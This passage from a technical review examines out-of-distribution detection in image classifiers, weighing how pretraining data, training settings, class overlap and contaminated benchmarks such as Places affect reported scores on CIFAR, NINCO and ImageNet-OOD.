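Pretraining data also weakens the link between accuracy and OOD detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examined 54 networks with nine architectures and six pretraining set-ups, using MSP. The paper reports that AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy among weaker networks. Above about 75% accuracy, OOD detection varied much more among equally accurate networks and depended more on their pretraining data.

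*How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) is the largest study of how pretraining affects ViTs. It evaluated 296 networks, all fine-tuned or trained to classify ImageNet-1k. A systematic experiment produced 222 of them by varying the pretraining set (ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k), the patch size, the augmentation and other settings. The rest started from CLIP. The main test used NINCO, which includes some OOD classes that closely resemble ImageNet-1k classes. A second test used 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise, which should be easy to reject.

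This pool includes ViTs of the same design with and without pretraining on a larger dataset, a comparison the CIFAR experiments lacked. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k clearly produced the best detectors. With the Mahalanobis score, the best of them wrongly accepted fewer than 30% of NINCO images at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Some wrongly accepted only about 40% even before fine-tuning. No network trained only on ImageNet-1k or pretrained with CLIP achieved a rate that low with any score.

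With the maximum logit score, more accurate networks generally did better on NINCO, whatever their pretraining data. With the Mahalanobis score, CLIP-based networks did much worse than others of similar accuracy, and often accepted more than 90% of NINCO images as in-distribution. CLIP had trained on far more images than ImageNet-21k contains, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Müller and Hein suspect that the training objective is the cause. CLIP learns by comparing the angles between image and text features, which may not produce the compact clusters that the Mahalanobis score needs. However, the CLIP networks also had different fine-tuning settings, which makes this comparison less direct than the one between the two ImageNet sets.

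Two training settings were particularly important. Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, and the learning rate controls how far each update moves them. The table compares four ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k with the same light augmentation and no dropout. AUROCs are for the Mahalanobis score, and a network fails a synthetic test if it accepts at least 10% of the images.

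| Weight decay in pretraining | Learning rate in fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, NINCO (%) | AUROC, synthetic (%) | Synthetic tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 84.4 | 94.3 | 99.9 | 0 of 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 83.5 | 93.6 | 77.4 | 16 of 17 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 81.4 | 13 of 17 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 83.7 | 93.0 | 65.6 | 15 of 17 |

All four networks have similar accuracy and do well on NINCO, but only one reliably rejects the easy synthetic images. Among the other networks in the pool, one with 84.5% accuracy failed 13 synthetic tests, while one with 79.4% passed them all. Someone who chose a network by accuracy, or even by its near-OOD score, could therefore get a detector that accepts noise. With the maximum logit score, the four networks had almost no trouble with synthetic images, but their AUROC on NINCO was about two to three points lower.

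Müller and Hein recommend pretraining on ImageNet-21k with the larger weight decay and choosing the network with the highest validation accuracy in pretraining. They then recommend fine-tuning it with the smaller learning rate and using the Mahalanobis score. They tentatively suggest that weight decay helps to organise the features and that a small learning rate preserves that organisation. Even so, fine-tuning consistently improved the Mahalanobis results of the pretrained networks.

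Broad pretraining may help by supplying features that, as Winkens and colleagues argued, a classifier doesn't otherwise need to learn. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a small ResNet trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 53.7% when the OOD images were dogs. A network that has already learned thousands of classes is more likely to have features that distinguish dogs from cats.

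The same paper estimated how much information pretrained features contain by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD examples. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, this classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on ImageNet-1k versus ImageNet-OOD, a set of similar but unknown classes. Practical scores did worse because they are computed without OOD examples, which would show which features matter. For four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, using OOD images to choose the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average, so detection depends on which features the detector uses as well as on the quality of pretraining.

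Results from newer networks suggest that feature quality matters more than any one ingredient. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) compared pretrained ViTs on detecting defects in manufactured objects, which is a different problem from recognising unknown classes. With the same detector and 784 patches per image, DeiT, a ViT pretrained with labels, scored 98.4%, while DINOv2 and the base DINOv3 both scored 99.8%. Across the networks tested, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet explained 91% of the variation in defect detection ($R^2=0.91$). This agrees with the findings of Vaze and colleagues but seems to conflict with those of Krumpl and colleagues, possibly because a linear probe measures what the pretrained features contain, while the accuracy of a fully trained classifier also reflects techniques that can damage those features.

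### Remaining confounds

No experiment described here isolates the cause of the 2021 result on CIFAR itself. The obvious missing control is a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. The only network trained from scratch that Fort and colleagues show alongside their ViT features is a small ResNet. Even that control would leave some doubt, because a ViT trained on only 50,000 images would probably classify much less accurately, so pretraining and accuracy would again change together.

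The BiT, MLP-Mixer and ViT networks also each had their own pretraining recipe. Changing the weight decay or learning rate was enough to ruin some of Müller and Hein's detectors, so part of the gap between BiT and ViT could come from such settings instead of the architecture.

Image resolution is another possible difference, because pretrained networks need CIFAR's 32-pixel images enlarged, and the best size may vary between networks. In the defect-detection study, increasing the image width from 224 to 448 pixels raised DeiT's score from 97.7% to 98.2%, and increasing it from 224 to 392 raised DINOv2's from 99.3% to 99.6%. These small gains came from photographs that show more detail at higher resolution, whereas enlarging a CIFAR image adds no detail.

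Another possible cause is the content of the pretraining data. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) conjectures that pretrained ViTs may do well on the CIFAR pairs because ImageNet-21k already includes the CIFAR classes.

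## Had the pretrained models already seen the "unknown" classes?

ImageNet-21k contains cats, trucks and ships. So when Fort and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10, the network had already trained on labelled photos of the same kinds of object as the OOD classes, even though those classes were not part of its task. Critics can object that the 96% result measures how well a network rejects familiar objects outside its task, and shows little about how it would handle objects it has never seen. OpenHybrid and the other detectors trained from scratch did not have this earlier exposure.

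### How much the classes overlap

The overlap is large. Hendrycks and colleagues list 153 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes as related to CIFAR-10. More than half are dog breeds, and the rest include tow trucks, trailer trucks, ostriches, tabby cats and Siamese cats. ImageNet-21k should contain all 153, since *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which introduced NINCO, treats ImageNet-1k as a subset of ImageNet-21k.

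The known classes also overlap with the pretraining data. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) counts 61 CIFAR-100 classes that are broader versions of ImageNet-1k classes. Pretraining could therefore help simply by giving the network better features for the hundred known classes. It would support the objection only if it helped by teaching the network what an unknown class, such as truck, looks like.

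Having seen the OOD classes in pretraining may be necessary for an AUROC of 96%, but it is not sufficient. The BiT, MLP-Mixer and ViT networks that Fort and colleagues compared were all trained on ImageNet-21k labels, yet their Mahalanobis AUROCs ranged from 81.7% to above 95%. The 2019 network of Hendrycks and colleagues was trained on all 153 related classes, at the same 32-pixel resolution as CIFAR, but its AUROC on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 did not improve.

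### Outside the task, or outside everything learned

One reply to the objection is that people also know these categories. The person who scored 96% in Fort and colleagues' test had seen thousands of cats and trucks, and that would not count as cheating. A deployed system may likewise use whatever knowledge it has. Bitterwolf and colleagues define an OOD image as one that contains no object from the known classes, regardless of what the network saw in pretraining.

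The objection and the reply concern two different questions, whether an input lies outside the task and whether it lies outside everything the model has learned. For an app that identifies ten garden pests, a ladybird is outside the task, but any large photo collection includes ladybirds. An insect that biologists described last month is outside both the task and what the model has learned. The CIFAR score is evidence about cases like the ladybird, but much weaker evidence about cases like the new insect.

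Both kinds of input occur in practice. Rabino, Alliegro and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenPatch* that every model's knowledge stops at some date, so a deployed model will eventually encounter something new. Miyai, Yu and colleagues argue in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* that familiar OOD inputs become more common as pretraining sets grow, and that a malicious user could deliberately submit web images that a model has already seen.

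Pretraining overlap also differs from an outright error in building a test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents that scored 32.6%, well below chance. The "unknown" class was memos, but the classifier had been trained on memos as a known class, and the detector's examples of normal documents included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the detector scored 91.1%. The CIFAR tests don't have this flaw, because the two collections share no classes.

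### The 153-class removal

The direct way to test the objection is to remove the relevant classes from pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2019 with their list of 153 classes, and pretraining kept most of its benefits on CIFAR-10:

- On deliberately manipulated images, accuracy was 1.04% lower than with full pretraining.
- With wrong training labels, the average error was 14.5%, compared with 15.9% for full pretraining and 28.7% without pretraining.
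- With unbalanced classes, the error rate rose by 2.1%. The gap between pretraining and SMOTE, a method that creates synthetic examples of rare classes, was 12.6%.

They concluded from the first test that the pretrained networks did not depend on having CIFAR-10-related images in the pretraining data. But they did not report OOD detection for the reduced pretraining set. Their three tests also used CIFAR-10 as the *known* dataset, so the removal shows that a network can do without earlier exposure to the classes it has to recognise, while the objection is about the classes it has to reject. Testing that would have required a CIFAR-100 classifier pretrained without the 153 classes, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set.

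Their Tiny ImageNet experiment came closer, because the pretraining data included neither the known classes nor those of one OOD set, the ImageNet-21k classes outside ImageNet-1k. Pretraining slightly lowered the AUROC on that set. But the same kind of network also failed to improve on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, where the pretraining data overlapped with both datasets, so the drop doesn't clearly support the objection.

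### Familiar classes can be easier or harder to detect

Miyai and colleagues took ResNet-50s and small ViTs (ViT-S) pretrained on ImageNet-1k, some with labels and some without, and trained only a new last layer on the known classes. They deliberately chose OOD images from classes the networks had seen in pretraining, using new photos from ImageNet's validation and test data. The main OOD set was ImageNet-30. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, they used only 13 of its 30 classes, including acorn, dragonfly and toaster, to avoid overlap with the known classes. One of the 13 is digital clock, a questionable choice because CIFAR-100 has a class called "clock".

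The table gives their results, in percent, for CIFAR-100 classifiers scored with MSP. DINO, iBOT, BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2 are pretraining methods that use no labels.

| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy | AUROC, ImageNet-30 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | With labels | 75.73 | 89.54 | 75.68 |
| ViT-S | iBOT | 78.45 | 55.51 | 74.42 |
| ViT-S | DINO | 76.49 | 56.62 | 73.29 |
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 73.77 | 79.98 | 73.88 |
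| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 76.54 | 72.50 | 72.87 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 76.33 | 71.67 | 73.28 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 71.91 | 49.23 | 69.22 |

On CIFAR-10, the three ViTs scored within 2.4 points of one another. On the familiar ImageNet classes, the ViT pretrained with labels scored 89.54%. DINO scored 56.62%, not far above chance, although it classified the known images slightly more accurately.

Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to linear separability, which is how easily a flat boundary in feature space can separate a class from the others. Pretraining with labels pulls all images of a class together, so the acorns form a compact group away from the known classes. When the pretraining doesn't use labels, the acorns are scattered and some land among the known classes.

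A classifier with two known classes shows why scattering matters for MSP. Its confidence depends only on the difference $m$ between the two logits:

$$\max_c p(c\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|m|}}.$$

Suppose typical known images have $m=4$ or $m=-4$, which gives a confidence of 98%. If the acorns form a compact group with $m$ between −0.5 and 0.5, their confidence never exceeds 62%, and MSP ranks them all as more unusual than the known images. If they are spread evenly between −6 and 6 instead, a third get a higher confidence than a typical known image.

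The example also shows a gap in the explanation, because a compact group could just as well sit at $m=5$, where MSP would accept every acorn. Separability helps only if the group also lies away from the regions of high confidence. Miyai and colleagues draw the boundaries but don't measure them. They do show that the networks had almost the same confidence on known images, while those pretrained without labels were much more confident on the familiar OOD images, as their account predicts.

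The failure also occurred with methods other than MSP. For MoCo v2 with CIFAR-100, the maximum logit score did even worse, at 35.8%, and replacing the single new layer with a three-layer classifier gave 49.1%.

### Resolution as a second difference

The known CIFAR images in these tests were blurry because they had been enlarged from 32 pixels to 224, while the ImageNet photos were sharp. Some of the results could therefore reflect blur rather than class. Miyai and colleagues also tested known classes with sharp photos, where the gap between the two kinds of ViT was much smaller. DINO trailed the ViT pretrained with labels by 33 points on CIFAR-100, but by only five on Food-101 (dishes) and four on Caltech-101 (assorted objects). But MoCo v2 still trailed its labelled counterpart by 25 points on Food-101.

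Two sets of sharp photos, iNaturalist (wildlife) and SUN (scenes), provide a better check. They resemble ImageNet photos in style but contain no ImageNet-1k classes. The table gives AUROCs in percent for CIFAR-10 classifiers built on ResNet-50 and scored with MSP.

| Pretraining | ImageNet-30 (familiar classes) | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 95.77 | 87.31 | 89.85 |
| BYOL | 86.02 | 83.63 | 88.40 |
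| SwAV | 81.05 | 87.45 | 88.69 |
| MoCo v2 | 69.39 | 73.79 | 78.69 |

The network pretrained with labels scored higher on the familiar classes in ImageNet-30 than on the other two sets, while SwAV scored lower on the familiar classes. SwAV was almost 15 points behind the labeled network on ImageNet-30 but about level with it on the other two sets. Blur cannot explain this pattern, because all the OOD photos are sharp. The pattern is good evidence that earlier exposure to a class affects detection, and that the type of pretraining determines whether the exposure helps or hurts.

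The choice of score also matters. Miyai and colleagues found that distance to the nearest known images in the frozen features detected ImageNet-30 almost perfectly. For DINO with CIFAR-100 as the known set, the AUROC rose from 56.62% with MSP to 100%. This may be because the features separated sharp photos from blurry ones. On CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, where both sets are blurry, the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels reached only 81.6% with nearest neighbours, compared with 88.3% with MSP. But DINO also reached 99.9% with nearest neighbours when Food-101 was the known set and both sets were sharp, so a difference in sharpness is not the only possible cause.

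These results apply mainly to linear probing. When Miyai and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10, DINO's MSP result on ImageNet-30 rose from 80.0% to 99.1%, while the result for the ViT pretrained with labels rose from 98.2% to 99.4%. They suggest that fine-tuning makes the network forget the OOD classes. If so, the ViT pretrained with labels should have lost the benefit of knowing those classes, but it improved too. Fine-tuning may instead have pulled the known classes into tighter clusters. Fort and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network, so the harm seen with DINO under linear probing does not necessarily affect their result.

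### Does CIFAR-10 count as familiar?

Miyai and colleagues would answer no, because they count an OOD image as familiar only if it resembles the pretraining data in both class and appearance. They assume that the network has no information about CIFAR images, because these are far less detailed than ImageNet photos. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* gives some support, noting that ImageNet classifiers do badly on CIFAR images because of the low resolution, despite the shared classes.

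Pretraining did provide some information about CIFAR-10, however, and the dataset is probably best described as partly familiar. With frozen features and a new last layer, the ViT-S pretrained with labels classified 92.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so much of what it learned from sharp photos carried over to blurry ones. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 might help more of it carry over, because it teaches the network how familiar objects look at 32 pixels.

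The same network scored 89.54% on ImageNet-30 and 75.68% on CIFAR-10, but these scores can't answer the question because the datasets differ in more than familiarity. ImageNet-30 is more familiar to the network, but its images are also sharper, and its acorns and toasters are less like the CIFAR-100 classes than CIFAR-10's trucks are.

### Unknown classes inside and outside ImageNet-21k

Another way to test the objection is to leave the pretraining data unchanged and compare OOD classes that they contain with ones that they don't. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this in an appendix, using the ImageNet-1k classes as the known classes. They divided NINCO's 64 OOD classes by whether ImageNet-21k has a matching class, though the match is often broad, such as "newt" for the marbled newt. They compared networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k with networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, and noticed no substantial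 difference between the two groups of classes in how pretraining changed the results.

Their tables include seven network designs both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. The next table shows by how many percentage points pretraining reduced FPR95, here the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when 95% of ID images pass. A negative figure means that pretraining made detection worse. The number after some names is the image width in pixels.

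| Network | MSP, no overlap | MSP, overlap | Mahalanobis, no overlap | Mahalanobis, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (384) | 13.5 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 12.7 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| Swin V2-B | 6.1 | 20.9 | 18.8 | −1.8 |
| DeiT III-B (384) | −2.5 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| DeiT III-B (224) | 1.3 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| BiT | 4.5 | 12.1 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 14.1 | 14.6 | 3.5 | −1.1 |
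| Mean | 7.1 | 13.9 | 21.2 | 13.5 |

With MSP, every network gained more on classes that ImageNet-21k contains, which is consistent with the objection. With the Mahalanobis score, six of the seven gained more on classes that ImageNet-21k lacks. The exception was the ViT, the design behind the 2021 result, but about three-quarters of its improvement remained on classes without overlap. Pretraining can evidently help a detector reject classes that were never labelled in its pretraining data.

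Bitterwolf and colleagues urge caution about the split because the groups differ in difficulty and size, with nine classes in one and 55 in the other. Their class list suggests that the nine are the ones without overlap. With only nine classes, a change of 45 points on one class moves the group's average by five points. Even when a class's label is missing from the pretraining data, the object may still appear in pretraining photos with other labels.

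One NINCO class, the Galápagos fur seal, shows that a detector may fail to use what the network learned in pretraining. ImageNet-1k has a class for sea lions but not for fur seals. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21k labeled 92% of the NINCO photos as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. Yet the best detector in the study, a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k and scored with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the same photos as known.

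Two broader surveys of networks disagree about the effect of overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21k, was much higher for networks whose pretraining included similar images, while their accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. The paper attributes this to the wider range of features such networks learn. But *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) reports that pretraining on ImageNet-21k, or on billions of Instagram photos, did not harm detection of easier OOD classes but worsened it for the hardest ones. Its researchers had expected harm because these networks had seen the OOD classes in training. Both surveys compare existing networks that differ in more than their pretraining data, so neither can isolate the effect of overlap.

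### A test with newly discovered bacteria

Fort and colleagues also studied a case where the final OOD classes were absent from pretraining. The task was to identify bacteria from DNA sequences 250 letters long. OOD detection matters here because 60–80% of the sequences in a real sample can come from bacteria nobody has studied. The ten known classes were bacteria discovered before 2011. Sixty classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 served as OOD examples for validation, and another sixty, discovered after 2016, served as the final OOD test.

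They pretrained a BERT-style transformer on unlabelled sequences by hiding 15% of the letters and having the model predict them. It predicted 48.35% of the hidden letters correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four letters. They then fine-tuned it to classify the ten known bacteria. The table compares its results, in percent, with those of an earlier convolutional network without pretraining.

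| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 85.93 | 65.84 | 64.75 |
| Pretrained transformer | 89.84 | 73.53 | 77.49 |

The best AUROC rose from about 66% to 77%, and this gain cannot come from the model having already seen the test bacteria. The result is encouraging for the harder problem of detecting inputs outside everything the model has learned, but 77% is still far from reliable.

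The comparison does not show that pretraining caused the gain, because the architecture changed at the same time. Training a transformer of the same size on only the labelled sequences would have separated the two effects, but Fort and colleagues report no such control. They also added the unlabelled validation data to the pretraining set "to boost the performance". Those data include the sixty OOD classes from 2011–2016, so the network was pretrained on many bacteria outside its task, some perhaps closely related to the test classes. They also used labelled validation data from both groups to choose the final version of the network.

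### The missing experiment

A limited literature search found no image experiment that removes the OOD classes from pretraining and then measures OOD detection. In the closest experiment found, Rabino and colleagues pretrained networks on 47,000 three-dimensional shapes in 1,156 classes, then used the frozen features to detect unknown objects in real scans, with computer-made models as the known examples. Removing pretraining classes related to the known and test objects lowered their results only slightly. This is evidence against the objection, but the removal affected the known and unknown classes together, and detection was modest even before it, with an average AUROC of 72.0% for one of their main networks.

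For CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, the experiment would need at least four versions of the same ViT. One would train on all of ImageNet-21k, one without the classes related to CIFAR-10, one without those related to CIFAR-100, and one without an equal number of unrelated photos. The last is a control for the loss of data. After identical fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the effect of having seen the OOD classes would be

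$$\text{AUROC}(\text{unrelated photos removed})-\text{AUROC}(\text{CIFAR-10 classes removed}).$$

If the difference were close to zero, general features would explain the 2021 result. If the score without the CIFAR-10 classes fell back towards 85%, the objection would be largely right. A negative difference would mean familiarity had made the OOD images harder to detect.

Removing everything related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data would also take away useful training for CIFAR-100, because CIFAR-10's trucks are so similar to CIFAR-100's pickup trucks and buses. Cars would also still appear in the background of street scenes, so someone would have to filter the photos by their content as well as their labels.

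The results also vary a lot from run to run. Five repetitions of the original ViT-B/16 experiment had a standard deviation of $\sigma=7.86$ points with the Mahalanobis score. The difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, so detecting a five-point effect at two standard errors would take about 20 fine-tuning runs for each version. With MSP, which varied less, about eight would be enough. Pretraining four networks would take much more compute than the fine-tuning. To reduce it, the experiment could pretrain on ImageNet-1k and use the list of 153 classes that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2019.

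## Do the gains hold on harder and cleaner tests?

Fort and colleagues also tested their approach on full-sized photographs. They fine-tuned a ViT, again pretrained on ImageNet-21k, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k and used the scene photos of Places365 as the OOD set. The AUROC was 82.79% with MSP, 87.35% with the Mahalanobis score and 89.43% with the maximum logit score. Earlier researchers had obtained 79% with MSP and 83% with the maximum logit from a ResNet-101. The gain was four to six points, much smaller than on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, and the Mahalanobis score was no longer the best.

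These numbers are hard to interpret, because many photos in Places contain objects that belong to ImageNet-1k classes.

### Known objects in the OOD images

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of the OOD test sets commonly used with ImageNet-1k. They left out unclear cases and counted the images that showed an object from a known class.

| OOD test set | Images with a known object (%) |
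|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy split | 53.4 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard split | 41.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

This test-set contamination has two sources. Sometimes a whole OOD class falls under a known one. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" while ImageNet-1k has "hay", and most of the fungi in Species are mushrooms, another ImageNet-1k class. In other cases the class is new but the photo also shows something known, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures. The Places figure comes from 50 scene classes that other researchers had picked because they seemed absent from ImageNet-1k. Fort and colleagues used Places365 without that selection, so their test may have contained even more known objects.

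Contamination of the OOD test set with ImageNet-1k objects penalises stronger models. One photo shows a pole beside an almost empty desert road, and "pole" is an ImageNet-1k class. A ViT recognises the pole and gives it a high probability, so the benchmark records a missed OOD image. A weaker ResNet-50 doesn't recognise the pole and has low confidence in every class, so the benchmark counts the image as detected. In another photo, the ViT correctly identifies oranges behind a flying fox. The ResNet-50 wrongly classifies the picture as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the benchmark again counts it as detected.

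A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. If a share $p$ of the "OOD" images contains known objects, the measured AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}=(1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}}+p\,A_{\text{known}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the AUROC on the truly OOD images and $A_{\text{known}}$ is the AUROC on the contaminated ones. An ideal detector has $A_{\text{clean}}=1$ and recognises known objects wherever they appear, so it ranks the contaminated images no higher than ordinary ID images and has $A_{\text{known}}=\tfrac12$. Its measured score is then $1-p/2$, or about 70% on Places and 79% on the hard Semantic Shift split. A detector can exceed this only by rating pictures of known objects as more unusual than ordinary ID images. If Places365 is as contaminated as the audited selection, the 89.43% that Fort and colleagues report must come partly from such pictures. A wide view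 of a harbour does look quite unlike ImageNet's usual photo of a single boat, but a detector that rates it as unusual for that reason has not detected an unknown class.

Contamination also hides differences between detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured a ViT's FPR95, here the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted, on the audited images before and after removing the contaminated ones. Removing them lowered FPR95 on Species by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score, and on Places by 19.6 and 26.3 points. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent mistakes on Species were images that did contain known objects.

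### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid this problem. It has 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes. More than half are classes of plants, animals and fungi, and the others include dishes, scenes and equipment from a nursing home. The researchers first checked each class against dictionaries, biological classifications and the definitions behind ImageNet's labels. They applied those definitions strictly. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because an ImageNet-1k class lists "orangutan" among its names, even though the class's scientific name refers only to the Bornean species.

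They then inspected every image themselves instead of paying crowd workers, and removed any that were ambiguous or showed even part of a known object. To help them remember the 1,000 classes, they displayed a ViT's top five predictions beside each image. This may favour ViTs slightly, because people are more likely to spot a known object when its class is among those predictions.

The table gives results for several ImageNet-1k classifiers. FPR95 is again the share of OOD images wrongly accepted, averaged over the 64 classes. The "best" columns use whichever tested score worked best for each network, so those results are somewhat optimistic.

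| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy (%) | FPR95, MSP (%) | FPR95, best (%) | AUROC, best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 81.1 | 69.5 | 57.1 | 87.3 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0 | 51.9 | 27.5 | 95.0 |
| BiT | None | 78.0 | 78.8 | 64.1 | 84.9 |
| BiT | ImageNet-21k | 82.3 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 92.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 84.4 | 64.7 | 58.6 | 86.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.3 | 47.2 | 40.5 | 92.5 |
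| EfficientNet-B7 | None | 84.9 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 88.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT-300M | 86.8 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 86.6 |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 86.2 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 89.2 |
| ViT-B | CLIP, then ImageNet-12k | 87.0 | 48.8 | 39.1 | 92.5 |
| ViT-L | CLIP, class names only | 74.3 | – | 67.1 | 81.1 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k still clearly helps on clean data. It cut the ViT's best error rate by more than half, from 57.1% to 27.5%, and also helped the two convolutional designs. Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement. The pretrained BiT classified only 82.3% of the known images correctly, yet it was a much better detector than networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone that reached 85% accuracy.

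Other kinds of pretraining improved detection much less. A network trained with JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million photos, was more accurate than its counterpart but no better at detection. CLIP using only class names did worse than ordinary ImageNet-1k classifiers. Fine-tuned CLIP networks were among the most accurate in the study, but became competitive detectors only after intermediate training on ImageNet-12k, a large selection of ImageNet-21k classes. With MSP, CLIP-based ViTs were the best detectors on the older, contaminated test sets, but a pretrained ConvNeXt beat them on NINCO.

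Even the best detector, the ViT with the Mahalanobis score, almost always failed on some classes, though its average error was 27.5%. It accepted 91% of the cat-faced spiders as known, confusing them with the known class "barn spider", a mistake people might also make. But it also accepted 84% of the donuts and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, apparently mistaking them for bagels and burritos.

### Synthetic unit tests

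NINCO comes with the 17 sets of artificial images that Müller and Hein later used to compare ViTs. Bitterwolf and colleagues call these sets unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of that set's images as in-distribution.

Many detectors that did well on photographs failed the tests on synthetic images. Three feature-based scores, Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM, each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. A ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k accepted every completely black, white or grey image when scored with the Mahalanobis distance, but none of them with MSP. The Mahalanobis score did pass the tests on the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k. A single average over natural photos would not have revealed these failures, which matter in practice because a covered lens or a broken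 sensor can produce a black or grey frame.

### Separating new objects from new kinds of picture

An OOD photo can differ from the training images by showing a new class (semantic shift), or by coming from a different kind of camera or website or having a different artistic style (covariate shift). A detector that responds to style may score well on a benchmark without being able to recognise a new object. Two benchmarks are designed to isolate semantic shift by drawing both known and unknown classes from ImageNet.

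The close and distant unknown classes that Vaze and colleagues used in their ImageNet experiments are part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark, which they proposed in 2021. ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree, in which "elephant" sits below "mammal" and "mammal" below "vertebrate". If $d(u,k)$ is the number of steps in the tree between an unknown class $u$ and a known class $k$, the total distance of $u$ is

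$$D(u)=\sum_{k\in\text{ImageNet-1k}} d(u,k).$$

They sorted the other ImageNet classes by this total and put the close ones in the hard split, often called SSB-hard, and the distant ones in the easy split. With a ResNet-50 and the maximum logit score, the AUROC was 78.7% on the easy split and 72.8% on the hard one. Similarity mattered far more than the number of unknown classes, since increasing that number from 1,000 to 10,000 with randomly chosen classes lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

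The benchmark also covers birds, cars and aircraft, with a separate class for each type. The birds are labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, and an unknown species counts as hard if it shares most of them with a known one. The maximum logit score reached 88.3% on easy birds and 79.3% on the others. For aircraft, it reached 90.7% on the easy classes and 82.3% on the others. Vaze and colleagues pretrained on Places without labels for these tests, instead of the usual ImageNet, because ImageNet contains some of the same classes.

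On the ImageNet splits, a ViT detected unseen classes better than its accuracy on known classes would predict, but its pretraining data unavoidably included categories from both "unseen" splits. NINCO is a better test of whether the gains depend on this overlap, because some of its classes have no counterpart in ImageNet-21k. Pretraining improved detection on those classes too.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) took more care to remove known objects when they built *ImageNet-OOD*. They started from ImageNet-21k and discarded every class above or below a known one in the tree, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also discarded all living things, because the tree classifies these inconsistently. For instance, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but has no link to the cattle class. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones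 by sight, and another six removing mislabelled images. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It complements NINCO, which consists largely of the species that ImageNet-OOD leaves out.

To find out what detectors respond to, Yang and colleagues compared it with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in unusual styles, such as paintings. They divided both sets into 100 groups by visual distance from the nearest ImageNet-1k photo and scored each group with a ResNet-50. At equal distance, recent detectors flagged unusual renderings of known objects more readily than new objects. Zooming in on a photo of an ostrich left the predicted class unchanged but made two of these detectors rate the photo as far more unusual. Across nine detection scores and 13 network designs, the newer scores improved very little on MSP at recognising new classes.

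Strong pretrained features do not solve this test either, as the earlier result with the largest DINOv2 network showed.

### OpenOOD v1.5

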